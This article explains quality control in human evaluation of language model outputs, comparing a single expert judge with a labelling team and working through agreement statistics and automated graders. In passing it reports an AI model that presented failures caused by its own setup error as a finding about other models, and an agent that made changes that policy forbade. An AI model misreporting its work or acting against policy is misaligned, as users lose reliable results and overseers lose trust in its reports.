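# Quality control in human evaluation of language model outputs: one expert or a labelling operation

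## What can go wrong when people judge model outputs?

In human evaluation, people read a language model's outputs and judge how good they are. Developers use these judgements to decide which faults to fix and which version to release, and researchers use them to support published claims about what models can do. Software now does much of the grading, but developers commonly check it against human judgements, so errors in those judgements carry over into the automated grading.

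Judging a model's output is a form of measurement. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that people who evaluate generative AI face the same difficulty as social scientists in establishing whether an instrument measures the intended concept. In human evaluation, the instrument is a rater with a set of instructions, and readers of published research often learn little about either. Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, extracted details of 2,667 human labelling tasks from 1,603 papers on language processing. Authors reported how they recruited raters for 90.4% of the tasks, but reported whether they trained them for only 18.7%. Studies that evaluated models gave less detail than studies that built datasets. When a paper doesn't mention training, readers cannot tell whether the raters had any.

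Suppose an online shop draws 100 of its support chatbot's replies from its logs and wants each one marked pass or fail. One reply is to a customer who asks to return headphones after 40 days. The chatbot apologises for the inconvenience and sends a return label. The reply is courteous and clear, but it breaks the shop's policy of accepting returns only within 30 days.

### Two ways to organise the judging

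The shop can give all 100 replies to one expert, such as its head of customer support, who knows the returns policy, its exceptions and the complaints that follow a bad answer. The expert reads and marks each reply, and may note the cause of any fault. The expert may never write down the standard they use. The shop gets only one verdict per reply, so it can't compare the expert's judgment with anyone else's.

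The alternative to a single expert is a labelling operation, in which a group of raters follows written criteria, called a rubric. Two or more raters judge the same reply independently, the organisers train everyone to apply the rubric in the same way, and somebody settles disagreements and records how. Artstein (2017), in *Inter-annotator Agreement*, describes the usual way to build one. The organisers write guidelines, have several raters try them on a sample, study the disagreements, revise the guidelines and test again. Full-scale work starts once agreement on the sample is high enough, though a single rater may then judge each remaining item.

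### Four sources of error

Some errors are random slips. A rater who knows the 30-day rule may still pass the headphones reply because it was the eightieth reply of the afternoon. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, trace such errors to lapses of attention, fatigue and unclear instructions, and advise short tasks or small batches. In their survey, 6 of 86 participants failed a simple attention check. One way to detect slips is to give the same person the same item twice, as *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) did with five repeated questions. This can overstate a rater's consistency because, as Artstein points out, people may remember their first answer.

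Raters also differ in severity, meaning that some consistently mark more harshly than others. For example, if replies explain the refund rules correctly but omit the link to the form, one careful rater may fail them all while another passes them all. In *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), a test of a chatbot that answers students' questions about policy, three people scored the correctness of 43 answers from 0 to 2 and averaged 1.140, 1.279 and 1.302. The same three people averaged 1.641, 1.615 and 1.641 when scoring whether the answers rested on the source documents, so the rater who was harshest on correctness was not the harshest on this criterion.

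Specialists in educational testing estimate severity with the many-facet Rasch model, which *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) sets out for people's scores on test items. Carried over to a chatbot and a pass/fail verdict, it reduces to:

log(chance of a pass ÷ chance of a fail) = quality of the chatbot − difficulty of the question − severity of the rater

The terms share one scale, so a difference in severity corresponds to a difference in the chance of passing a reply. If a lenient rater has a 90% chance of passing a certain kind of reply, a rater one unit more severe has about a 77% chance of passing it. Severity can also drift over weeks of work, so testing programmes keep checking it.

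A third kind of error is a mistake that all the raters share. If the shop cut its returns period from 60 days to 30 last month and nobody told the raters, every one of them will pass the headphones reply. Comparing their verdicts cannot reveal the error, because the verdicts match. Shared mistakes can also come from human bias. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) found that cues about who wrote a comment sway people's judgements of fallacies more than language models' judgements. These errors spread when human labels are used to test an automated grader, a model that judges outputs in place of a person. A grader that repeats the humans' errors gets credit for matching them, which *AltRA-Test* (2026) describes as a limit of every test of this design.

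Finally, the rubric may measure the wrong thing. If the shop's rubric requires only that a reply be polite, complete and on topic, a careful rater will apply it correctly and still pass the headphones reply. Kraus and Kroll retell how UCLA researchers sorted television programmes by type of violence and concentrated on getting their raters to agree. The raters did agree, but *America's Funniest Home Videos* ended up in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. The guidelines in *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (2026) are a milder example. They count a response as correct if it contains a reference answer, and the rater need not verify any further claims unless they are absurd. That rule is reasonable for testing a model's factual knowledge, but in customer support it would pass a reply that gives the right returns address and invents a handling fee.

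Raters can disagree without any of them being wrong. *GrowLoop* (2026) includes a chatbot's reply to a person about to be late on the third day of a new job because of subway maintenance. One rater thought the user needed reassurance, while another found the advice logical and thorough. Both views are reasonable. Whether a shop's chatbot sounded warm may likewise have several right answers, unlike whether it stated the returns period correctly. If the shop wants a single verdict on warmth, it has to decide whose opinion counts.

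### Reliable and still wrong

Judgements are reliable to the extent that repeating them would give the same results, and valid to the extent that they capture the quality they are meant to capture. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) follows a standard division in measurement theory, which treats random error as a problem of reliability and systematic error as a problem of validity. Harsh rating can cause either problem. When some raters are harsher than others, their disagreement lowers reliability. When all are equally harsh, they agree, so the bias in their results goes unnoticed.

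When two raters contradict each other on a plain question of fact, at least one of them is wrong. Raters who agree can also be wrong, because two observers "may well share the same prejudice while still being objectively wrong" (Artstein and Poesio, 2008, *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*).

Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, measured how wide the gap can be for an automated grader. Im ran 2,160 simulated customer-service conversations in which an AI agent could change airline bookings and retail orders. The grader judged each conversation twice and returned the same verdict 98.2% of the time. Two people independently labelled 120 of the conversations and, after resolving their disagreements, identified 11 in which the agent had made a change that policy forbade, such as cancelling a booking that did not qualify. The grader passed all 11, and still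 passed 10 when it was given the full-length conversations. A stronger model passed 6. When that model also had the policy document, it caught all 11 but failed most of the correct conversations. Many human raters would probably pass the headphones reply just as consistently and for a similar reason, because the conversation ends pleasantly.

### Measuring agreement

Nobody can observe reliability directly, so evaluators measure how often raters agree. Suppose two raters at the shop judge all 100 replies independently, with these results:

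| | Rater B passes | Rater B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A passes | 85 | 5 | 90 |
| Rater A fails | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

Percentage agreement is the share of replies on which the raters' verdicts match. Here both raters pass 85 of the 100 replies and both fail 5, so agreement is 90%. But each rater passes nine replies in ten, and two people who do that will often agree even without reading the replies. If both gave verdicts at random at those rates, they would both pass a reply 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time and both fail it 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time, for an expected agreement of 82%.

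Cohen's kappa, the most common correction for chance with two raters, is the share of the possible agreement beyond chance that the raters achieved:

kappa = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

Artstein and Poesio show that when one verdict is rare, kappa is close to the proportion of one rater's rare verdicts that the other rater also gave. Rater A failed ten replies and rater B failed five of those ten, which gives 0.50, and a small correction lowers this to 0.44. The raters agree on nine replies in ten overall, but on only half of the failures that either one reports.

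Percentage agreement is less informative when failures are rarer. Artstein gives the example of a text of over 19,000 words and symbols, of which about 200 are instances of what the raters are looking for. Two raters who each marked 200, with no overlap, would still agree on 98% of the text. In *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (2026), two groups of people gave identical scores 97.05% of the time on one measure of conversation quality, but kappa was −0.01, slightly worse than chance. Nearly all the conversations had earned the top score. Most of the labels may well be right despite the low kappa, but the sample held too few poor conversations to show whether the raters could recognise one.

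Changes in kappa also need careful interpretation. Im's two raters initially agreed on policy compliance in 65.0% of conversations. After they settled on a common criterion and judged again, agreement rose to 74.2%, but kappa was still only 0.306. Both raters had begun to answer "compliant" more often, which raised the agreement expected by chance to about 63% (calculated from the published figures). Some other agreement figures are uninformative because the study design guarantees them. In *PACE* (2026), three people made a yes-or-no judgement on each of 600 items. They were unanimous on 72.5%, and the paper counts the "2 out of 3 agreement" on the rest as further evidence of consistency, although at least two of three people must agree when there are only two options.

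Kappa in Cohen's form requires two raters who label the same items. Krippendorff's alpha handles any number of raters, gaps where some raters skipped some items, and scales on which a near miss should count for less than a wide one. It works from disagreement:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Kraus and Kroll needed Krippendorff's alpha because each of their 80 participants saw only ten of the 50 questions, plus a control question. *Unjamming Deferrals* needed it because its three raters used a scale on which a 1 against a 2 is a smaller disagreement than a 0 against a 2. When two raters give pass/fail verdicts and no ratings are missing, the choice between the two measures hardly matters. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to these measures, calls them equivalent in that case, and by Artstein's formulas they very nearly are. Alpha for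 the shop's 100 replies is 0.447.

Thresholds for acceptable agreement are conventions, and Artstein and Poesio call the choice of an adequate level "little more than a black art". A score of 0.44 is "moderate" under the bands that Landis and Koch proposed in 1977, which the CBU statistics Wiki reproduces in *Benchmarks for kappa*. *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* (2026) uses tiers taken from Krippendorff, under which any alpha below 0.67 is "unreliable". *Demo* (2025) cites 0.60 as an industry standard for kappa and adds in a footnote that many texts call for 0.80.

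Beckler, Thumser and colleagues (2018), in *Reliability in evaluator-based tests*, tried to calculate an acceptable alpha for one task, timing events in a video, instead of relying on convention. They simulated 4,900 raters with different mixtures of random and systematic error and worked out how large the error could be at each value of alpha. When they tested trained human raters, all had an alpha above 0.9, higher than the usual threshold of 0.8, but one still had a relatively high error. The acceptable alpha depends on how much error is tolerable for the decision being made.

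A single coefficient can also average over very different tasks. Artstein describes four raters who scored the coherence of replies from a question-answering character, with an overall alpha of 0.786. Alpha was 0.794 on direct answers but 0.097, close to chance, on replies in which the character dodged the question. The raters could tell evasions from answers but could not grade one evasion against another. The shop would benefit from calculating agreement separately for refunds, delivery questions and complaints.

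### What the judgements are for

How much each error matters depends on what the shop wants to do with the verdicts, and there are four common uses.

The first is finding failures. The shop wants a list of faults to repair, and the table has 15 candidate replies that at least one rater failed. A false alarm only means looking at a reply again, so modest agreement among raters is tolerable. The replies also don't need to be a representative sample. The serious errors are faults that every rater overlooks or that the rubric leaves out.

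A team that is ranking systems, such as a current chatbot and its proposed replacement, needs only the difference between their scores. If a harsh rater judges both systems, both scores fall and much of the harshness cancels out. It does not cancel out if the harsh rater judges one system and a lenient rater judges the other. Lenient raters can also make systems hard to tell apart by scoring them all near the top. In *MARO* (2026), which compares systems that answer questions about Korean policy reports, one reviewer gave the top correctness score to 80% of one system's answers and 73% of the other's, and 70 of that reviewer's 100 comparisons were ties. The six reviewers also split four to two over which system was more correct, so a team that asked only one of them could have ended up with either ranking.

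An estimate of an absolute rate, such as the shop's claim that 90% of its chatbot's replies are acceptable, requires a sample that represents the traffic, and a rater's severity directly affects the published figure. Individual mistakes can cancel out. Both raters in the table report a failure rate of 10%, although they agree on only five of the failing replies. But when failures are rare, even random mistakes tend to raise the reported rate. Suppose 10 replies in 100 are bad and a rater gets 5% of verdicts wrong, on good and bad replies alike. On average, the rater misses 0.5 bad replies, wrongly fails 4.5 good ones, and reports a failure rate of 14%.

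The most demanding use is labelling each output correctly, which the shop needs if it plans to train a model on the labels or test an automated grader against them. Errors that would cancel out in a total still leave wrong labels. The shop has to settle each of the ten replies the raters disagreed on, by a third rater's vote or by discussion. Im's raters judged each of 120 conversations on three criteria. They disagreed on at least one criterion in 62 conversations, and had to resolve each case and write down why.

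## What does one expert's judgement assure?

Hamel Husain, an AI product consultant, and Shreya Shankar, who researches evaluation methods, argue that most small and medium-sized companies need only one judge. In *How many people should annotate my LLM outputs?* (2025), they recommend appointing a domain expert as a "benevolent dictator" who decides what counts as good work. Colleagues can offer opinions, but the expert makes the final decision. For a mental health chatbot the expert would be a psychologist, for a legal document tool a lawyer, and for the online shop its head of customer support.

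Husain and Shankar teach a paid course on the method, so they gain when companies adopt it. They have taught more than 5,000 engineers and product managers, and in *AI Evals* they answer their students' questions, warning that the answers are "sharp opinions about what works in most cases". *A Field Guide to Rapidly Improving AI Products* (Husain, 2025) draws on work with more than 30 companies. That experience is good evidence that a team can improve a product with one judge. Someone would have to run the same project with one judge and with two to learn how much the second would have added.

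### Why appoint one person?

One argument for using a single expert is consistency, since the team never stalls over whose verdict to follow. Willison (2024), in *Creating a LLM-as-a-Judge that drives business results*, gives the same reason when summarising an earlier guide by Husain, saying that one expert is better than many because the scores stay consistent. But the scores seem consistent partly because no second rater checks them. The shop's two raters each failed ten replies and agreed on only five of them. Had the shop employed just one of the two, it would have received a list of ten failures with no sign that half were open to dispute.

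What one expert's judgement assures depends on the question. If a shop wants to know whether a model's reply sounds warm enough, somebody has to choose a standard, and the head of customer support is a sensible person to do it. That expert's verdict then settles the matter, much as an editor's verdict settles a newspaper's house style. But the written policy determines whether the shop accepts returns after 40 days, so the expert can get that question wrong.

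The expert also has knowledge that nobody has written down. Husain and Shankar give the example of a support agent that passes refund requests to a human, as company policy requires. A reviewer might realise how frustrating customers find the process only after reading several of these conversations. A reviewer who starts with a detailed rubric may be so busy checking each item that they miss the problem. Husain and Shankar also want reviewers to record faults that the model could not have avoided, which an outside rater with a checklist would have little reason to do. For example, if a chatbot tells a customer that an order has shipped but gives no tracking link, the reviewer should note the missing link even if the chatbot has no way to fetch one.

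Using one expert is also quick, at least at first. As a minimum, *AI Evals* recommends that the expert spend 30 minutes reviewing 20 to 50 outputs whenever the team makes a significant change. That allows 36 to 90 seconds per output, which is enough for a support reply but not for a long report. The expert needs no training and has no colleague to settle disagreements with. The method as a whole takes more time. Husain and Shankar spent 60–80% of development time on error analysis and evaluation in their own projects.

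Finally, the person who finds a fault can help to fix it. Husain describes an education start-up whose product manager, a specialist in learning design, explained teaching principles in slide decks that engineers then translated into instructions for the model. Since those instructions are in plain English, he advises letting the specialist write them directly. At Nurture Boss, which makes an AI assistant for apartment rentals, the founder's team wrote notes on dozens of conversations and noticed that the assistant often mishandled dates in requests such as booking a tour "two weeks from now". The team wrote tests for the different kinds of date error and raised the success rate on such requests from 33% to 95%.

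The Nurture Boss result is a before-and-after comparison on tests that the team built around faults it had already noticed. It is convincing evidence that the date problem was real and that the team largely fixed it, but it provides no evidence about faults the team did not notice. That limitation may be acceptable for a team that wants to find something worth repairing this week.

Husain and Shankar allow that a large organisation, or one that works across several domains, may need more than one judge. Their example is a multinational company whose users have different cultural backgrounds. They say such a company should measure agreement between its judges with Cohen's kappa or a similar statistic. But they add that one expert is often enough even in larger companies, and that a team that feels it needs five specialists to judge one conversation may have given its product too broad a scope.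 This last point applies better to a start-up, which can narrow its product, than to a hospital whose patients' questions routinely involve both a pharmacist and a surgeon.

### From free notes to labelled examples

The procedure in *AI Evals* starts with records of whole interactions, including the user's messages, the model's replies, and any documents or tools the model used. The expert reads at least 30 of these records and writes free-form notes on whatever looks wrong from the user's point of view. Husain and Shankar suggest noting the first failure in each record, because an early mistake often causes later ones. They also advise waiting to investigate causes until the team has decided which problems to fix.

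The expert reviews the first 30 records without suggestions from an AI model, since these could bias what the expert notices. After that, an AI agent can search the remaining records for similar failures, and the expert accepts or rejects each suggestion. The expert also sorts the notes into types of failure and counts the notes of each type. At the shop, notes such as "sent a label, order 40 days old" and "refunded a clearance item" might go under "ignores limits on returns". Husain and Shankar recommend reviewing about 100 varied records in all, and more if the expert is still finding new types of failure or revising existing ones.

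The team can fix many of these faults immediately. For the rest, it may want a test to run after every change. If a fixed rule can identify the failure, as with a missing tracking link, a few lines of code are enough. A failure that takes judgement to recognise needs an automated grader, for which Husain and Shankar recommend 100 to 200 expert-labelled examples of each failure type. At a minute per label, five failure types would take the shop's expert between 8 and 17 hours, so a team has reason to build graders only for the failures that matter most.

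For each label, the expert decides whether the AI achieved the desired outcome, yes or no. Willison explains that the expert also writes a critique giving the reasons in enough detail for a new employee to understand. The critiques later go into the automated grader's instructions as worked examples. Husain prefers pass/fail verdicts to a scale from 1 to 5 because judges struggle to tell a 3 from a 4, and because companies that use such scales end up asking which scores count as a pass anyway.

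### Criteria drift

Husain and Shankar put free-form notes before the rubric because people's standards change as they read outputs. Shankar and colleagues named this "criteria drift" in *Who Validates the Validators?*, which Husain quotes. They wrote that people need criteria to grade outputs, but "the process of grading outputs helps them to define that very criteria". So nobody can write a complete rubric before seeing a wide range of outputs.

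Husain saw this while working with Phillip Carter of the software company Honeycomb on a feature that turns users' questions into database queries. Carter, an expert on the product, was judging the queries, and said that seeing the model's reasoning "made me realize I wasn't being consistent" about certain edge cases.

Criteria drift can make the reported fault rate wrong even when it improves the standard. Suppose that, in a sample of 100 replies from a shop, ten correctly refuse a late return but don't mention that the customer could exchange the item instead. The expert, who is the shop's head of customer support, passes these replies at first. After judging 40 replies, she remembers how many complaints such refusals cause and starts to fail them. If four of the ten were among those first 40, the shop would report this fault in 6% of replies, although it is present in 10%.

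The remedy is to judge the first 40 again by the new standard. This matters even more if the labels will be used to build an automated grader, because the grader would otherwise learn from contradictory examples.

The expert's change of mind can also distort comparisons over time. If the expert judges the old chatbot in March, before the change, and its replacement in April, after it, the replacement will look ten percentage points worse even if the two write identical replies. The shop can avoid this by having the expert judge both sets of replies together, in shuffled order and without knowing which chatbot wrote which.

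### What an expert cannot see alone

Standards can also slip for no good reason. In *Eight reports, one bar*, Schipper (2026) describes judging eight entries in a three-day competition on responding to AI incidents. The organisers expected each report to take 20 to 30 minutes, including written feedback. Schipper read seven in one long evening and the eighth the next day. He expected his standard to move between the first report and the last, however carefully he read, so he wrote down four things in advance and later checked his scores with a script. He found that his standard had dropped by three quarters of a level.

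This is one judge's account of eight reports, so it can't establish how much experts drift in general. It does show that a judge who was watching for drift still drifted. The reports he read late had an advantage over those he read early, which could easily change the order of two reports of similar quality. On a pass/fail scale, the same drift would change only borderline verdicts, but it would be harder to notice.

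Repeating the judgements can reveal random slips. If an expert gets a share *e* of verdicts wrong, and the slips on two occasions are independent, the two sets of verdicts will match on this share of outputs:

self-agreement = (1 − e)² + e²

The first term covers outputs the expert judged correctly both times, and the second covers those where the expert slipped both times. If 5% of verdicts are slips, self-agreement is 90.5%. An expert who changes about one verdict in ten on a second reading is therefore probably slipping on about one in twenty each time. This estimate is too low if the expert remembers the first verdict, or if some outputs are confusing enough to cause the same slip twice.

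High self-agreement also does not reveal an error that the expert makes every time. A head of customer support who still believes that the returns period is 60 days will pass the headphones reply today and again next month. The automated grader in Im's study made the same kind of consistent error on changes that policy forbade.

A lone expert also cannot measure their own severity. In the many-facet Rasch model, if the chatbot's quality and the rater's severity both rise by one unit, the chance of a pass stays the same. A 90% pass rate could therefore come from an excellent chatbot and a harsh judge, or from a mediocre chatbot and a lenient one. More verdicts from the same person cannot separate these explanations, so the shop needs another rater or some outputs whose quality it already knows.

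### Failures that never reach the expert

Even a perfect judge can only find failures that turn up in the sample. If a failure occurs in a share *p* of outputs, each randomly chosen output has a chance of 1 − p of being free of it. The chance that all *n* outputs are free of it is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of seeing the failure at least once is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| How often the failure occurs | Chance of seeing it in 30 outputs | In 100 outputs | In 300 outputs |
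|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of outputs | 79% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 1% of outputs | 26% | 63% | 95% |
| 0.1% of outputs | 3% | 10% | 26% |

A sample of 100 will almost certainly contain the common failures, which are usually the ones a team wants to fix first. It has a 63% chance of containing a failure that affects one reply in 100, and just under a 10% chance of containing one that affects one in 1,000. If the shop's chatbot sends 10,000 replies a month, the rarer failure reaches about ten customers. This hardly matters if the failure is a clumsy greeting, but matters a great deal if the chatbot gives out another customer's address.

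The same arithmetic applies to the advice to stop reviewing when new records contain no new kinds of failure. A failure that affects 1% of replies will be absent from 20 random records 82% of the time. A run without new failures is therefore good evidence that the expert has seen the common ones, but only weak evidence that they have seen the rare ones.

In addition to random sampling, Husain and Shankar recommend a varied sample and suggest looking for outliers and for records with user complaints. This can reveal rare failures much sooner, but the formula no longer applies, and the share of failures in such a sample doesn't estimate the share in ordinary traffic. An agent that searches for failures like those already in the notes helps less here, because it mostly finds more of what the expert has already seen.

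The formula also assumes that the expert recognises the failure every time it appears. If they notice it only half the time, the chance of finding a 1% failure in 100 outputs drops from 63% to 39%. Reading more outputs can make up for an unlucky sample, but it won't help an expert who is mistaken about the returns policy, because they will never notice the fault. Finding it takes a different reader or a check against the policy.

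### Inexpensive checks

A team can test much of this without setting up a labelling operation. The expert can judge the same 100 replies again two weeks later, in a new order and with the earlier verdicts hidden. At a minute per reply, this takes under two hours. The direction of the changes is as informative as their number. Random slips should turn passes into fails about as often as fails into passes. If six verdicts change and all six go from fail to pass, the expert has probably become more lenient, since six random slips would all go the same way only about 3% of the time.

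A second reader can check part of the sample. That part should come from the replies the expert passed rather than those the expert failed, because any faults the expert missed will be there. In the shop's example, rater A passed 90 replies, and rater B would have failed five of those. If B had read only 20 of the 90, chosen at random, B would still have had a 72% chance of seeing at least one of the five. B should judge the replies before seeing A's verdicts, because people tend to accept an answer they have already been shown.

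Written reasons let other people check a verdict without judging the reply from scratch. A bare "pass" on the headphones reply gives a colleague no reasoning to check. If the expert has written "within 60 days, so the return is fine", anyone who has read last month's policy change can spot the mistake. Reasons are less useful when the expert overlooked something altogether. "Polite, sent the label" accurately describes the headphones reply, and a colleague would have to notice that the note doesn't mention the order date.

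### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

In February 2026, Anson Ho, a researcher at the AI trends research group Epoch AI, tested whether models could do his job. In *How close is AI to taking my job*, he counted a task as complete only if he would want to use the result. The models failed every task. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, wrote an article that looked fine on the surface but had enough problems with style and factual accuracy that he would rather have rewritten it from scratch.

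No panel of raters could judge better than Ho whether he would use an article, but his verdict does not establish whether another editor would have rejected it.

In October, Epoch AI published a larger test of six models on 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres and research design (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Each model received roughly the information a new employee would get, and its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

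Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the rubric items on average. A score of 100% would have meant that Epoch could safely hand over the task. They treat 65% as a failure because Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of those pieces of work from an employee. They also caution that the models may have earned their points on the easier items. The average leaves out at least one success, a basic chart-making task that Epoch dropped from the test after Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart at the first attempt.

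A knowledgeable judge can catch errors that a checklist might miss. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but gave them too small a budget of tokens, the units of text that a model processes, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A rater with a checklist might well have passed the report because it stated a clear finding and backed it with a figure. The judge had to know how such experiments go wrong to reject it.

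In a note on its *Kelly Hong* page, Epoch AI describes the tasks as "manually graded by our own standards", meaning that people graded the work by the standard Epoch sets for its employees. In their summary, Hong and colleagues do not say who the graders were, how many graded each task, or whether they knew which model had produced the work. These details could affect the result. A grader who knows that a chart came from a model may look harder for faults, or may be impressed that a model could make it at all. The test was also about whether models could do the jobs of Epoch's own staff, which is a good reason to hide from graders who made each piece of work.

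A harsh standard would have little effect on the ranking of the six models if the same graders judged them all, but the claim that no model is good enough to replace an employee depends on how strict the graders are. Epoch could test their strictness by mixing its own staff's finished work with the models' outputs and not telling the graders which is which. If the staff's work averaged 85% instead of 100%, a model scoring 65% would be 20 points behind the staff rather than 35.

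The November test covered six models, including the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met Epoch's standard for work by an employee, not even the two at the top of its index of benchmark results.

### Extending the expert with an automated grader

One expert cannot read 10,000 replies a month. The usual solution is to have the expert label a few hundred and build an automated grader that imitates those labels. In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) recommend using automated graders to replace or supplement non-expert human graders, arguing that automated graders cost less and are about as accurate. They don't suggest replacing experts, and someone still has to supply the labels that the grader is tested against.

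*AI Evals* recommends dividing the labelled examples into three sets. Between 10% and 20% can appear in the grader's instructions as worked examples. The team uses another 40–45% to test and improve those instructions. It keeps the remaining 40–45% for a single final test, because a grader repeatedly adjusted to suit certain examples will look better on them than on new ones. The second and third sets should each contain 30 to 50 passes and 30 to 50 fails where possible.

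That requirement is hard to meet when failures are rare. To find 60 examples of a failure that affects 1% of replies, the shop would have to read about 6,000 random replies, so it will probably search for likely failures instead. But that search may find mainly obvious failures, which the grader judges well, and few of the subtle ones that occur in the traffic would be in the test.

Overall accuracy has the same weakness as percentage agreement: if 12% of replies are bad, a grader that passes everything agrees with the expert 88% of the time and catches nothing. Evaluators therefore report two rates. With a failure as the "positive" result, they are:

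- True positive rate (TPR): of the outputs that the expert failed, the share that the grader also flags.
- True negative rate (TNR): of the outputs that the expert passed, the share that the grader also passes.

Suppose the shop's grader has a TPR of 0.80 and a TNR of 0.95, and it flags 14% of this month's replies. The 14% is a mixture of real failures and false alarms. If the real failure rate is *r*, then:

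flagged share = r × TPR + (1 − r) × (1 − TNR)

Solving for *r* gives the corrected failure rate:

r = (flagged share + TNR − 1) / (TPR + TNR − 1) = (0.14 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.09 / 0.75 = 12%

In every 1,000 replies, 120 are bad. The grader catches 96 of these and misses 24. It also flags 44 of the 880 good replies, for a total of 140 flagged. The correction fixes the monthly figure but not the individual verdicts, so an employee who works through the 140 flagged replies will still find 44 with nothing wrong.

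The accuracy of the corrected failure rate depends on the accuracy of the measured TPR and TNR. Suppose the final test had 40 replies that the expert passed, and the grader wrongly flagged two of them, giving the TNR of 0.95. With one more false alarm, the corrected failure rate would have been 9%, and with one fewer it would have been 15%, so a single verdict changes it by about three percentage points. When failures are fairly rare, most replies are good, so a small error in the TNR affects many more replies than an equally small error in the TPR. A shop that wants a precise failure rate should therefore focus on labelling more good replies.

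The formula gives a negative number if the grader flags a smaller share of replies than its false-alarm rate. With a TNR of 0.95 and 4% of replies flagged, the answer is about −1%, which suggests that failures are rare or that the TNR is wrong. If TPR and TNR add up to 1, the denominator is zero. The grader is then just as likely to flag a good reply as a bad one, so its verdicts carry no information about which replies are bad.

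The correction also treats the expert's labels as the truth, so it estimates the failure rate that the expert would have reported after reading every reply. If the expert is wrong about the returns period, a grader that has learned the same mistake will have a high TPR and TNR, and it will pass thousands of replies like the one about the headphones.

### When the outputs change

TPR and TNR describe how a grader performs on a particular kind of output. When a team changes the model, its outputs change, and the old rates may no longer apply.

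The Remote Labor Index, for example, is a benchmark that gives AI agents 240 projects from freelance platforms and compares their work with what a human professional delivered for the same brief. In July 2026, an automated grader that its developers had tuned on the work of older models gave GPT-5.5 a success rate of 17.9%, while human graders gave it 6.25%.

Those percentages mean that the grader accepted 43 of the 240 projects and the humans accepted 15. The grader therefore accepted at least 28 projects that the humans rejected, or at least 12% of all the rejected work. A likely reason is that newer models' work no longer has the surface faults that made older models' bad projects easy to spot, but still has deeper ones.

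The correction formula would not have fixed the estimate if it had used rates measured on the older models. If, for example, the grader had accepted all of those models' good projects and only 2% of their bad ones, the corrected success rate for GPT-5.5 would have been about 16%, still more than twice the human figure.

Yet the grader still ranked the models well, which a generous grader can do if it is similarly generous to all of them. Its scores could have helped a team choose between two models, but would have badly misled a team publishing a success rate. To discover the error, that second team would have needed people to judge some of the new model's work. The 43 accepted projects would have been the place to start, since at least 28 of them had been accepted by mistake.

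## What is gained when several people judge the same output?

When one expert judges the shop's replies, every slip goes into the results. With three raters and a majority vote, a slip by one of them does no harm if the other two are right. Suppose each rater gives the right verdict on 80% of replies and they err independently, meaning that one rater's mistake on a reply makes another's no more likely. The majority is right when all three raters are right or when exactly one is wrong:

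0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 89.6%

The factor of 3 is there because any of the three raters could be the one who is wrong. Accuracy rises to 94.2% with five raters and 96.7% with seven. Going from one rater to three roughly halves the error rate, from 20% to 10.4%, and going from three to five nearly halves it again, to 5.8%.

Majority voting makes judgements less accurate on replies that most raters get wrong. If each rater has a 40% chance of noticing a subtle fault, a majority of three will notice it 35% of the time. A rater who is right on 80% of replies probably does better on easy ones and worse on subtle ones, so a majority vote mostly removes mistakes on the easy ones.

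### Mistakes that all the raters share

It is a strong assumption that raters who work from the same instructions make errors independently. Suppose 10% of the replies mislead every rater, perhaps because nobody told them that the returns period had changed. If each rater is still right on 80% of all replies, each is right on 88.9% of the others. A majority of three is right on 96.6% of those, or 0.9 × 96.6% = 86.9% of the total.

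| Number of raters | Majority is right if errors are independent | Majority is right if 10% of replies mislead everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 86.9% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 89.0% |
| 7 | 96.7% | 89.6% |
| Very many | approaches 100% | approaches 90% |

The shared mistakes also raise agreement, so a manager who saw only the agreement figures would choose the worse team. Three independent raters are unanimous on 52% of replies, and 98.5% of their unanimous verdicts are right. When all three misjudge the same 10% of replies, they are unanimous on 73% of replies, but only 86% of those verdicts are right.

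Raters sometimes make the same mistakes. Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, mention a project in which raters marking names in texts tended to miss the same hard-to-spot ones.

For automated graders, *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) puts a number on the problem. Nine language models judged 1,000 items, and all nine were wrong on 51 of them. Had their errors been independent, this would have happened less than once. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, and a standard formula converts that into an equivalent number of independent judges:

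effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

Here *k* is the number of judges and *r* is the average correlation between them. In the shop's example with shared mistakes, *r* is 0.44, so even a hundred raters would be equivalent to fewer than 2.3 independent ones. The formula describes how much more stable an average judgement becomes as judges are added, not how often a majority is right, but both gains level off because the judges share mistakes.

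*JABER* (2026) points out that automated graders can err together because they share training data, instructions or criteria. A team of human raters can do the same because they share a rubric and a trainer. A labelling operation that trains everyone to one standard reduces individual slips but spreads any mistake in the standard to the whole team.

### Weighting raters by their accuracy

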